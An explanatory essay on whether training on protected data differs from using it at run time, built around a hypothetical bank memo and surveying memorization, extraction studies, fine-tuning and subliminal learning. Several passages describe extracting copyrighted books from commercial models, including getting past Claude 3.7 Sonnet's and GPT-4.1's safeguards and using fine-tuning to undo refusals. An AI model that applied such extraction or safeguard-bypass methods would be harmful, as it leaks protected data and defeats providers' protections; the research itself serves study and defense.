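# Training on protected data compared with using it at run time

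## How data reaches a model in training and at run time

A document can reach an AI language model by two routes. A developer can train the model on it, which changes the model, or someone can give it to a finished model as input, which leaves the model unchanged. Many contracts, laws and company policies treat the two routes differently when the data is protected, meaning that a law, contract or professional duty restricts its use. Protected data includes trade secrets, client files, personal data, copyrighted works and inside information. These rules typically let an AI provider process such data to answer a request but forbid the provider to train on it.

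Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data that customers send through its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) unless the customer opts in. People with personal accounts for its ChatGPT service have to opt out, as Axios noted in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Similarly, according to the National Law Review, Memorandum M-25-22 requires US federal agencies to bar their vendors from training public or commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent.

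Suppose a bank advises a company called Alder, and a memo in the bank's files records Alder's secret plan to bid $42 a share for another company, Birch. Anyone who knew of the bid could buy Birch shares today and probably sell them for more once the news came out. Securities lawyers call this material nonpublic information (MNPI), meaning information not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade. The memo could reach a model that the whole bank uses in two ways. It could be in the model's training data, or it could be left out of that data and uploaded later by a banker on the deal who wants a summary.

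### The memo in the training data

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual structure as layers of simple processing units, with each weight giving the strength of one connection between units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the value of each weight.

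Software first splits the memo into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates that a token for its model Claude covers about 3.5 characters of English, so a 7,000-character memo would be about 2,000 tokens. The model then has to predict each token from the ones before it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright and AI, describes the model as a function f_θ, where θ represents all the weights. The function takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After training on enough fairy tales, a model will probably rate "time" as the most likely token to follow "once upon a".

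Now let the model reach the words "Alder will bid $" and give the token "42" a probability of 0.001. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Here that is about 6.9. Had the model given "42" a probability of one half, the loss would have been about 0.7. The training program works out how the loss L would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

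θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

Here ∇L is the list of those rates of change, one for each weight, and η sets the size of the step. After the step, "42" is slightly more probable in that place.

The program repeats this across the memo and every other document, usually averaging over many tokens before it takes a step. In a court filing that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, Anthropic refers to billions of texts and trillions of tokens. The finished model keeps whatever difference the memo's small steps made to the weights, which the steps for all the other documents also moved. It contains no separate file with the memo in it.

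Developers train a model in stages, and the memo could enter at any of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model starts with nearly random predictions and learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. According to Anthropic, a model fresh from pretraining can continue a document but is not much good at answering questions or following instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which shifts the model toward the patterns of that data. The Alder memo would most likely enter during fine-tuning, since a bank would more plausibly buy a general model and fine-tune it on its own files than build one from scratch.

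Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. When it uses human feedback, the model produces two or more answers to a request, people rank them, and training makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more probable. The memo might be part of the request. In that case, the model would not be trained to predict the memo's wording, but a preferred answer could mention the $42. All of these stages adjust the weights, so they all count as training-time exposure.

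### The memo at run time

When the banker uploads the memo, software again cuts it into tokens, but this time it places them in the context, which is the text available to the model while it answers one request. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. The context must hold everything in the request, including standing instructions, earlier messages, uploaded documents and tool results, as well as the answer. The company's current models hold up to a million tokens, enough for about 500 memos of this length.

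The tokens pass through the layers, with the weights determining how each layer affects the next, and the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole sequence through again until the answer is complete. The weights don't change during this process, but the memo can still completely determine the answer. If a user asks what Alder will offer, the model can reply "$42" because that figure is in its input. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, describes this ability to adapt to the context as a way of changing a model's behavior without changing its parameters (weights).

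A model appears to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier exchange with each new message. If a banker uploads a memo and a colleague then opens a new conversation, the memo is not in the new conversation's context, and the model's weights are the same as they were before the upload.

With retrieval, the banker does not have to upload anything by hand. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a request and puts them into the context. If a bank kept all its deal files in such a store, access to the $42 would depend on who had permission to search it. This is still run-time use, even if a thousand employees can search the store, because the weights stay fixed.

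After the model answers, copies of the memo may remain outside it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain the customer's text. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or a set expiry date passes. It may also cache intermediate results of the calculation for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work if the same text is sent again. These are all ordinary computer records that an engineer can find and erase. Some business customers obtain zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to keep their inputs and outputs after answering.

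### Why training might need the stricter rule

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) illustrates the worry behind these rules with two hypothetical cases. If a secret key that gives software access to an account slips into a session with an AI coding tool, could somebody else later ask for such a key and receive that one? If a company's owner discusses its future with ChatGPT, could a competitor learn the plans by asking about them six months later? The key would do harm only if the model reproduced it exactly, but the plans could leak in paraphrase.

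Applied to protected data in general, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data supplied at run time stays within one session, so it reaches only the person who supplied it.
2. Data used in training persists in the weights, and the same weights serve every later user.
3. Nobody can locate a given record in the weights or remove it from them.
4. Therefore training on protected data needs a stricter rule than run-time use.

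The conclusion also assumes that a rule should be stricter the farther information can spread and the harder it is to call back, though people who rely on the argument seldom say so. That is plausible enough for the Alder memo. The banker who uploads it already knows the price, and the bank can have the upload deleted. But a model trained on the memo answers questions from everyone at the bank, including traders, and if the premises hold, the bank could undo its mistake only by replacing the model. In this case the danger would end when the bid was published, perhaps within weeks, but there is no such date for a chemical formula that a company means to keep secret for decades.

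### Replies to the argument

Critics can argue that training data doesn't persist in any way that matters. The Alder memo would supply about 2,000 tokens among what may be trillions, and a few small adjustments to the weights might not preserve a price. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that much of what models do is generalize from large amounts of data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* goes further and says that models keep no copies of their training data, comparing a model to a teacher who, after long study, explains ideas without reciting the books. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject this broader claim because models do memorize some texts, meaning that a near-exact copy can be reconstructed from the weights. But critics need to show only that most records leave no recoverable trace, so that a ban on training mainly guards against something that rarely happens.

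Text that users enter at run time can also become training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that privacy researchers have focused too much on memorization and neglected what happens to this text. They report that Anthropic changed its consumer terms in September 2025 so that it would train on conversations unless the user opted out, and would keep them for five years rather than 30 days. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on a whole conversation if the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, even if the user had opted out of training. A banker who uploaded the memo from a personal account could therefore add it to the training data of a model with millions of users.

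Business customers get better terms, but those have also changed. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires businesses that use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, because some attacks can be detected only across several requests. OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect such attacks without keeping the text. If providers keep run-time data and sometimes reuse it, the premise that this data stays within one session does not hold in general, and a rule that restricts only training leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

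Someone who accepts every premise can still object that the rule is unenforceable, because an outsider cannot tell which route the data took. Suppose a trader elsewhere in the bank asks the model what a buyer might pay for Birch, and the answer is $42. The figure may come from the weights, from a file that retrieval placed in the context, or from a good guess based on Birch's published accounts, and the trader sees the same answer in each case. Whoever trained and ran the model holds the records that might show where the figure came from, but even they may be unsure. When two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's products questioned how its model had reached a famous proof, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) conceded that it was unlikely but possible that de-identified data from their usage had helped improve its models.

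### Trained on, readable, or seen

Complaints about AI and confidential data often confuse three questions. Did the developer train on the data? Could the model read it while working, either in its context or through a search? Did a person see it? Different ways of handling the Alder memo give different combinations of answers.

| What happens to the memo | Did anyone train on it? | Could the model read it while working? | Did someone outside the deal team see it? |
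|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic process fine-tunes the bank's shared model on it | Yes | No | No, unless an answer reveals it |
| One banker uploads it, and the provider keeps nothing | No | Yes, for that request | No |
| The bank puts it in a store that all staff can search | No | Yes, whenever a search fetches it | No, unless an answer reveals it |
| A safety reviewer at the provider opens the log of the banker's request | No | Yes, for that request | Yes |

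Providers also make separate promises about storage, staff review and training. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises not to store eligible customers' text after answering, not to let staff review it, and not to train on it without the customer's agreement. The company could keep one of these promises and break another. For part of 2025, a court order in the New York Times's lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep consumer conversations indefinitely. The order lapsed that September, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company still holds some conversations from April to September. A small legal and security team can open them, whether or not a model ever trains on them.

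A model can also train on data that it does not look up at run time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on his sessions with its coding tool or had access to them. By his account, the company said that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

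## When model weights store text that can be recovered

Trying to extract whole passages from finished models is one way to test whether training data persists in the weights in any way that matters, which critics doubt. Researchers first extracted such passages in 2021, and they have since recovered nearly entire novels from a commercial model. It is much less clear that anyone could recover a memo that appeared once in the training data.

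### What counts as memorization

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish four terms that people often confuse. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Reconstruction means obtaining the copy by any method, including direct analysis of the weights. Extraction means that a user intentionally gets the model to output the copy. Regurgitation means that the model outputs the copy, whether or not the user intended it.

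A trader who types the opening lines of the Alder memo to get the rest, and succeeds, has extracted it. If a junior banker asks for a sample memo to use as a template and the model produces the Alder memo, the model has regurgitated it. Even if neither ever happens, the model has memorized the memo if some method would recover it. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore call memorization a "back-end" matter, which depends on training, and extraction and regurgitation "front-end" matters, which depend on prompts and the surrounding software. A filter that keeps the memo out of answers doesn't change the weights. Whether a court would call those weights a copy is a separate question.

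Resemblance alone does not show that a model has memorized an image. When researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from its training data, which is memorization. Another generator, DALL·E 3, drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is easy to recognize, but there was no such picture to copy.

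### Measuring it

Researchers mostly measure memorization by trying to extract training text from the model. In the usual test, they take 100 consecutive tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), and count a success if it continues with exactly the other 50 (the suffix, about 38 words). The software normally picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prefix always leads to the same continuation and the test gives a yes or no.

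*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a test that always takes the model's first choice of token can miss memorized text. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right, but the correct 37th token was only its second choice, so the test took the wrong token and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Many commercial systems, however, choose tokens partly at random. When Hayes and colleagues sampled each token from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

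That chance, q, is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn. Researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate q in a single pass, without generating any text. Because q is the product of 50 numbers, it falls quickly as those probabilities drop. It is about one in a thousand if every correct token has a probability of 0.87, and less than one in a thousand trillion if each has a probability of 0.5.

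An attacker can also try more than once. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − q, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, and

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a probability q = 0.001 of success, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching 99% takes ln(0.01)/ln(0.999), or about 4,600 attempts. A script could send that many requests in an afternoon unless the provider limited them, so someone who tries repeatedly may still recover text that the model almost never reproduces in ordinary use.

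However, the attacker has to recognize the right answer when it appears. Hayes and colleagues point out that a thief can check a credit card number by other means. A trader who generated 4,600 continuations of the Alder memo and found dozens of different prices would have no such check, though the right price might appear more often than the others.

Exact matching causes a different undercount because it misses copies with even one word changed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, worked out how to include such copies. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix. Including just two slightly different continuations raised the total to at least 36%.

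The probability that a model will produce a near-copy of a passage is hard to calculate because there are so many possible near-copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token suffix in at most two places. Estimating their combined probability by repeated sampling can take about 100,000 samples for each passage. The new method builds continuations one token at a time, keeps only the most probable partial ones at each step (20 works well), and adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The sum can't exceed the true probability because it includes only some of the near-copies. The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

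Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors applied this to Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, an open model with published training data. They counted a passage as extractable if q was at least 0.001. By that measure, 1.42% of passages were extractable with exact matching, the usual test, and 2.57% when near matches also counted. More than 97% were therefore not extractable under either test. For a confidential memo, counting near matches can overstate the leak, because a copy that gives Alder's bid as $47 rather than $42 is nearly verbatim but useless to a trader.

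### Books from commercial models

The results that have attracted most attention come from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover 13 published books from four models then on sale. They supplied a short piece of each book's opening and compared what followed with the original, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text on request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had got past their safeguards. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, single runs gave these results:

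| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and a more persistent version of the procedure recovered more text from it. A low figure may therefore reflect good safeguards rather than little memorization.

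Ahmed and colleagues recovered more than 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their other attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and much of the right plot, but none of the text matched the book closely enough to count as recovered. All four models tested also failed to continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended, as one would expect if the successes came from memorization.

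A hundred dollars is a lot to pay for a children's book, which is easier to pirate elsewhere. But if a model had memorized the Alder memo as thoroughly as it had *Harry Potter*, that cost would not deter someone who wanted to know about a takeover in advance.

### What fine-tuning adds and what it uncovers

The bank's memo would probably enter a model through fine-tuning, which can also cause the model to output text it memorized much earlier.

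In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) studied a situation quite close to the bank's. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with five passes through the emails. One was Llama 2 7B, which writes from left to right. When given the text before each email address, it reproduced 35.9% of the addresses they looked for. The other two were diffusion language models, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text. When one of these, LLaDA-8B, was given the whole passage with only the address missing, it supplied 40.5% of the addresses. Across the two diffusion models, giving the text on both sides of the blank recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal information as giving only the text before it.

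Litigants and regulators often release documents with sensitive details blacked out, and a model of this kind might restore them. The percentages warrant some caution, though. Enron's emails have been public for two decades, so the models may already have been trained on some of them, and company addresses tend to follow a pattern that a model could predict.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning leads GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reproduce text from 81 copyrighted books. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced little, and no matching passage was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning the models on other books, the researchers recovered up to 85–90% of some of the test books, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated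 authors.

The models can't have learned the wording of other people's books from Murakami's novels, so Liu and colleagues infer that pretraining had put the text in the weights and that fine-tuning made it accessible again. Two other results support this inference. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and surely in the pretraining data, worked about as well for the one book they tried it on, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought out far less text. The other result comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta publishes both as a pretrained model and as a version trained to follow instructions. The pretrained version reproduced up to 92% of the words in a book. Instruction training cut the figure to between 10% and 25%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 50% and 80%.

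If a chatbot doesn't leak protected data, that is poor evidence that its weights contain none. A company could test its model, find no leaks, and then see them appear after customers fine-tune it.

### How much a model can hold

A model is far too small to memorize everything it trains on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit in bits. The paper starts from the idea that a model that predicts a text well can also compress it, since the software only has to record where the predictions go wrong. The space saved shows how much information the model holds about the text.

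With ordinary English, some of that saving comes from general knowledge of the language. To remove that effect, the researchers trained small models on strings of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing among 2,048 options takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits, and a model can reduce that number only if it has stored part of the string. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights could store about 5,100 of these strings.

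Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If the same rate applies, the model could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They put the training text at around 7 terabytes on disk, and it would take several times that uncompressed. The model therefore has room for at most about one two-thousandth of the text. Shared equally, its capacity comes to 0.002 bits per token, or about 4 bits for a 2,000-token memo, which is less than the nearly 7 bits needed to store an arbitrary two-digit price.

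The figure of 3.6 bits per weight does not apply to every model. It comes from models with at most 20 million weights, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight using a related method and a different model design. A lower figure strengthens the conclusion that models can't store most of their training text word for word.

The weakness of this defense is that models do not divide their capacity equally among training records, so a capacity limit shows that most records cannot be memorized but does not show which ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter*, which has some 80,000 words, far more than an equal share would allow. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and stresses how uneven memorization is.

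### Memorized or merely predictable

A model can produce text that it never trained on. It may correctly answer a sum that was not in its training data, or complete a stock legal disclaimer in a new contract. So a match between an output and a training document does not by itself prove that the weights store the document.

Morris and colleagues supported this point with experiments on real text. They carefully removed duplicates, trained models on larger and larger sets of 64-token passages, and tried to extract both those passages and others they had held back. With very small training sets, they could extract every training passage. As the sets grew, the success rate on training passages fell until it was almost the same as on the held-back passages. They concluded that all the apparent extraction at that point was generalization.

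The economist Tyler Cowen made a cruder version of the objection when the New York Times sued OpenAI. As Cooper and Grimmelmann recount, he joked that one could find the newspaper's lead article on a toothpick by measuring the toothpick in exactly the right way. The joke assumes that the recovered text comes entirely from the prompt.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) accept that there is a real problem and propose that researchers should run the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have seen, and claim memorization only where training text scores higher. In their simplest example, a good chatbot asked to repeat a passage word for word does equally well with training text and new text, so its success isn't evidence of memorization. They also tried a published method that searches for a prompt that makes the model produce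 a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but worked just as well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and, as a baseline, 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the passages it could not have memorized, so about 24% of the apparent extraction reflected predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a contaminated baseline passage. Studies that rely on short matches without a baseline can therefore badly overstate memorization, but the standard 50-token test is little affected.

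For a single document, the method gives a probability of error. Let N be the number of comparison texts. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose the bank has 999 deal memos that the model was never trained on, written to the same template as the Alder memo. If the model gives the Alder memo a higher probability than any of them, p is 1/1,000, which is the chance that a memo no more memorized than the others would rank first by luck. This calculation requires the comparison memos to closely match the Alder memo. If they were shorter or came from another department, the Alder memo might score higher for reasons unrelated to training. A low score does not prove that the text can't be recovered, because another prompt might still produce it.

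The baseline can also reveal memorization that ordinary tests miss. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors paired books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the later books had a probability above 10^−21, and for some pairs the maximum was even lower. A passage from an older book could therefore be very improbable and still exceed the baseline. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*.

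Most of that text cannot be recovered in practice. Someone would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10^−21, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the recoverable share of *The Da Vinci Code* drops to 12.3% verbatim, or 18.7% with near matches. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* therefore reserves the term "extractable memorization" for text that both exceeds the baseline and can be recovered within a realistic number of attempts.

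The main results on commercial models hold up against the objection. Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of 100 words or more, and they extracted nothing from the new novel they used as a check. The percentages from Liu and colleagues need more care, because they count matches as short as five words. In the experiments that tested one author's books after fine-tuning on another's, matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the total. But Liu and colleagues also checked unrelated books and found that chance matches were well below their results. Their longest passages are also hard to explain by prediction, since GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

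### From famous books to a memo seen once

The books in these studies are far from typical training data. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that earlier work had found heavily memorized. In the data from Liu and colleagues, the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads was strongly correlated with how much of its text was recovered (a rank correlation of 0.70). Among more obscure books, extraction of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, failed at the first step on all four commercial models, and Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no sign of having memorized *Killer Instinct*, even though the book was in its training data.

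Repetition is the most likely explanation. The web contains many copies of popular books and countless quotations from them, so a model trains on the same sentences many times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by inserting passages, biographies and other texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that differences in memorization could not come from the texts themselves. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set. The models memorized the same text less well when it was part of 500 billion tokens than when it was part of 100 billion. A model could also forget a text that appeared only early in training.

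Other work also finds that one appearance in the training data is seldom enough to make text recoverable. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that extraction required a fair number of repetitions, with diminishing returns after that. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), when a model seems to have memorized text from a single exposure, it has often rebuilt the text from a template or common phrases. However, when *Memory Dial* (2026) altered training to strengthen memorization, even text that occurred only once became easier for the model to predict, though the effect was weaker than for repeated text. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports a consistent finding that larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions, so experiments on models with a few billion weights may understate the risk in the largest ones.

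The critics have the stronger case when a memo appeared only once in the pretraining data. Nobody has shown that such a memo can usually be recovered, and most of the evidence suggests that it cannot.

But the bank would probably fine-tune, which makes nearly every factor worse. In 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data, a 2,000-token memo makes up about one part in 7.5 billion. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 documents of the same length, it makes up one part in 10,000. Developers often go through a fine-tuning set several times, as Wang and Asokan did, and because fine-tuning comes last, the model gets little or no later training in which it might forget the memo. The fine-tuning method also matters. In Savine (2024), *AI Safety*, a study of Llama 2 fine-tuned on reports of drug side effects, memorization increased with the number of adjustable weights, up to a point. Wei and colleagues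 caution that memorization works differently in fine-tuning and pretraining, so their results on dilution may not carry over exactly, but it is hard to doubt that fine-tuning raises the risk of memorization.

A bank's files might also hold six drafts of the memo, the email that circulated each draft, and a board presentation that repeats the memo's main paragraph. Unless someone removes these near-duplicates, the model trains on the key sentences many times, even though the bank's records list only one memo.

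The part of the memo that matters most is also the part that these tests handle worst. Its standard paragraphs, which the bank uses in every deal, are the likeliest to come back word for word, and they reveal nothing. The price is a token or two long, far too short for a match to prove anything. Savine describes an older measure that suits short secrets better. A tester puts a randomly chosen secret into the training data, then ranks every possible secret by the probability that the trained model gives it:

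exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

If the bank planted a fictitious memo with a bid chosen at random from 10,000 possible prices, and the model ranked that price first, the exposure would be about 13.3 bits, the maximum. A rank of 5,000 would give 1 bit, about what guessing would produce. Because the price was random, the model could have ranked it first only by great luck or by learning it from the memo.

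## What a model can learn from data without being able to quote it

Suppose the bank runs every extraction test on its fine-tuned model and recovers no sentence of the Alder memo. A trader who asks the model whether anyone is likely to bid for Birch might still get a more confident yes than public information supports. In that case the memo has influenced the model, meaning that training on it changed what the model does. Extraction tests check for wording, so they can miss this influence.

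### Wording, fact, method and skill

A model could learn at least four kinds of thing from the bank's deal files, and a duty of confidence doesn't cover them all equally.

| What the model learns | Example from the bank's files | Would passing it on breach confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The memo's sentences | Yes, if they contain anything secret |
| A fact | Alder will bid $42 a share for Birch | Yes, however the model phrases it |
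| A method | How the bank values companies like Birch | Possibly, if it reaches people outside the bank |
| A general skill | How to write a clear deal memo | Normally no |

The fact is Alder's secret, and a paraphrase reveals it as fully as a quotation would. The method is the bank's own secret, and the bank probably wants its own model to teach it to junior bankers. But if an outside vendor trains a shared model on the files, and the model then values companies the same way for a rival, the bank has lost a secret it took years to develop, even though no client's plans have leaked.

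Courts generally let employees who change jobs keep using their general skill and knowledge but not their former employer's trade secrets, and the boundary is often hard to draw. It is no easier to draw for a model, which could learn both kinds of information from the same memo. For example, "Buyers usually pay more than the market price" is common knowledge, while "this bank adds 15% when a second bidder is likely" might be a trade secret.

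### Facts that appear in no single document

Before training, a careful compliance officer might remove every document that mentions the bid. The remaining files might still contain records of a banker's trips to Alder's head office, a request for Birch's accounts and a draft loan of about the right size. Could a model infer the bid from these?

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested a much simpler version of this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. The researchers gave five well-known cities, including Paris, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these cities and others, using 5,045 examples for each renamed city. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No example revealed which city a name stood for, and the researchers used only comparison cities at least 2,000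 km away so that the model could not identify a city from a near neighbor. When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, with none of the examples in its context, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average.

In another test, each training example was the result of one coin flip. Some coins came up heads 70% of the time and others 80%, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two apart with 90% confidence. The models often gave the wrong figure when asked, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. From that difference alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4. Training data can therefore measurably influence a model even when its answers are too unreliable to use.

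Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the training examples in its context instead of fine-tuning it on them. The model did worse this way on every task, and it essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. This may not show that training conveys things that run-time use does not, because the researchers had picked tasks to show off learning from training and did not let the model reason step by step about the examples. A current model, which can take in far more text and reason about it at length, would probably do much better.

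The bank's situation is also harder than these tests, because the bank's files might contain a dozen hints about Birch among thousands of irrelevant documents, rather than 5,045 neat measurements. In 2024 the researchers thought models were unlikely to manage anything so complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so this ability may well have improved since.

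Later experiments found that models can also pick up broad habits from narrow data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and the model then behaved more generally as if it came from that century.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, wrote. Protected data could therefore influence a model that never trained on it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass on a trait even through output that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy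 of the same original model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered number sequences for each trait. The largest effects came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. When the teacher had instructions to love Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5. But the effect was inconsistent. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and one of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

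Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on how the student is fine-tuned. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. As they increased the number of extra weights, the effect first grew and then shrank, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that came before each request. Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with Qwen's default instructions, it did so in up to 50.4% when tested with those instructions, but in no more than 13.1% without them. With instructions that called the model ChatGPT, the corresponding figures were 97.9% and 13.3%.

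That seriously challenges experiments with numbers, though perhaps not all transmission of this kind. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary language, rather than numbers, carried a trait between models of different designs. Its own experiments repeated the process over several generations of models, and the traits mostly faded or held steady. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

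The models in these experiments passed on preferences and dispositions. Passing on a takeover price through a list of numbers would go far beyond that. But the results do undermine a common safeguard, searching generated data for a secret and treating the data as clean if the search finds nothing. Suppose the bank's fine-tuned model writes practice memos about imaginary companies, and a vendor trains on them after checking that none mentions Alder or Birch. The memos could still pass on the bank's way of valuing companies, without any hidden signal, because they would show the calculations.

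### Why removing names does not remove know-how

Vendors often offer to strip names and other identifying details from customers' data before training on it. This can protect the people in the data, but it may not protect the business that supplied it. Evan Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, gives the example of a manufacturer that provides an AI vendor with twenty years of equipment-failure records, along with its operating manuals, supplier analyses and troubleshooting guides. The vendor removes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, and uses the rest to improve its system.

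A manufacturer's competitor might gain much more from learning that a particular combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a failure than from learning exactly when one machine failed. That pattern comes from many records taken together, so removing names from them would not hide it. Even the way the manufacturer sorts its failures into types can reveal what it has learned about them.

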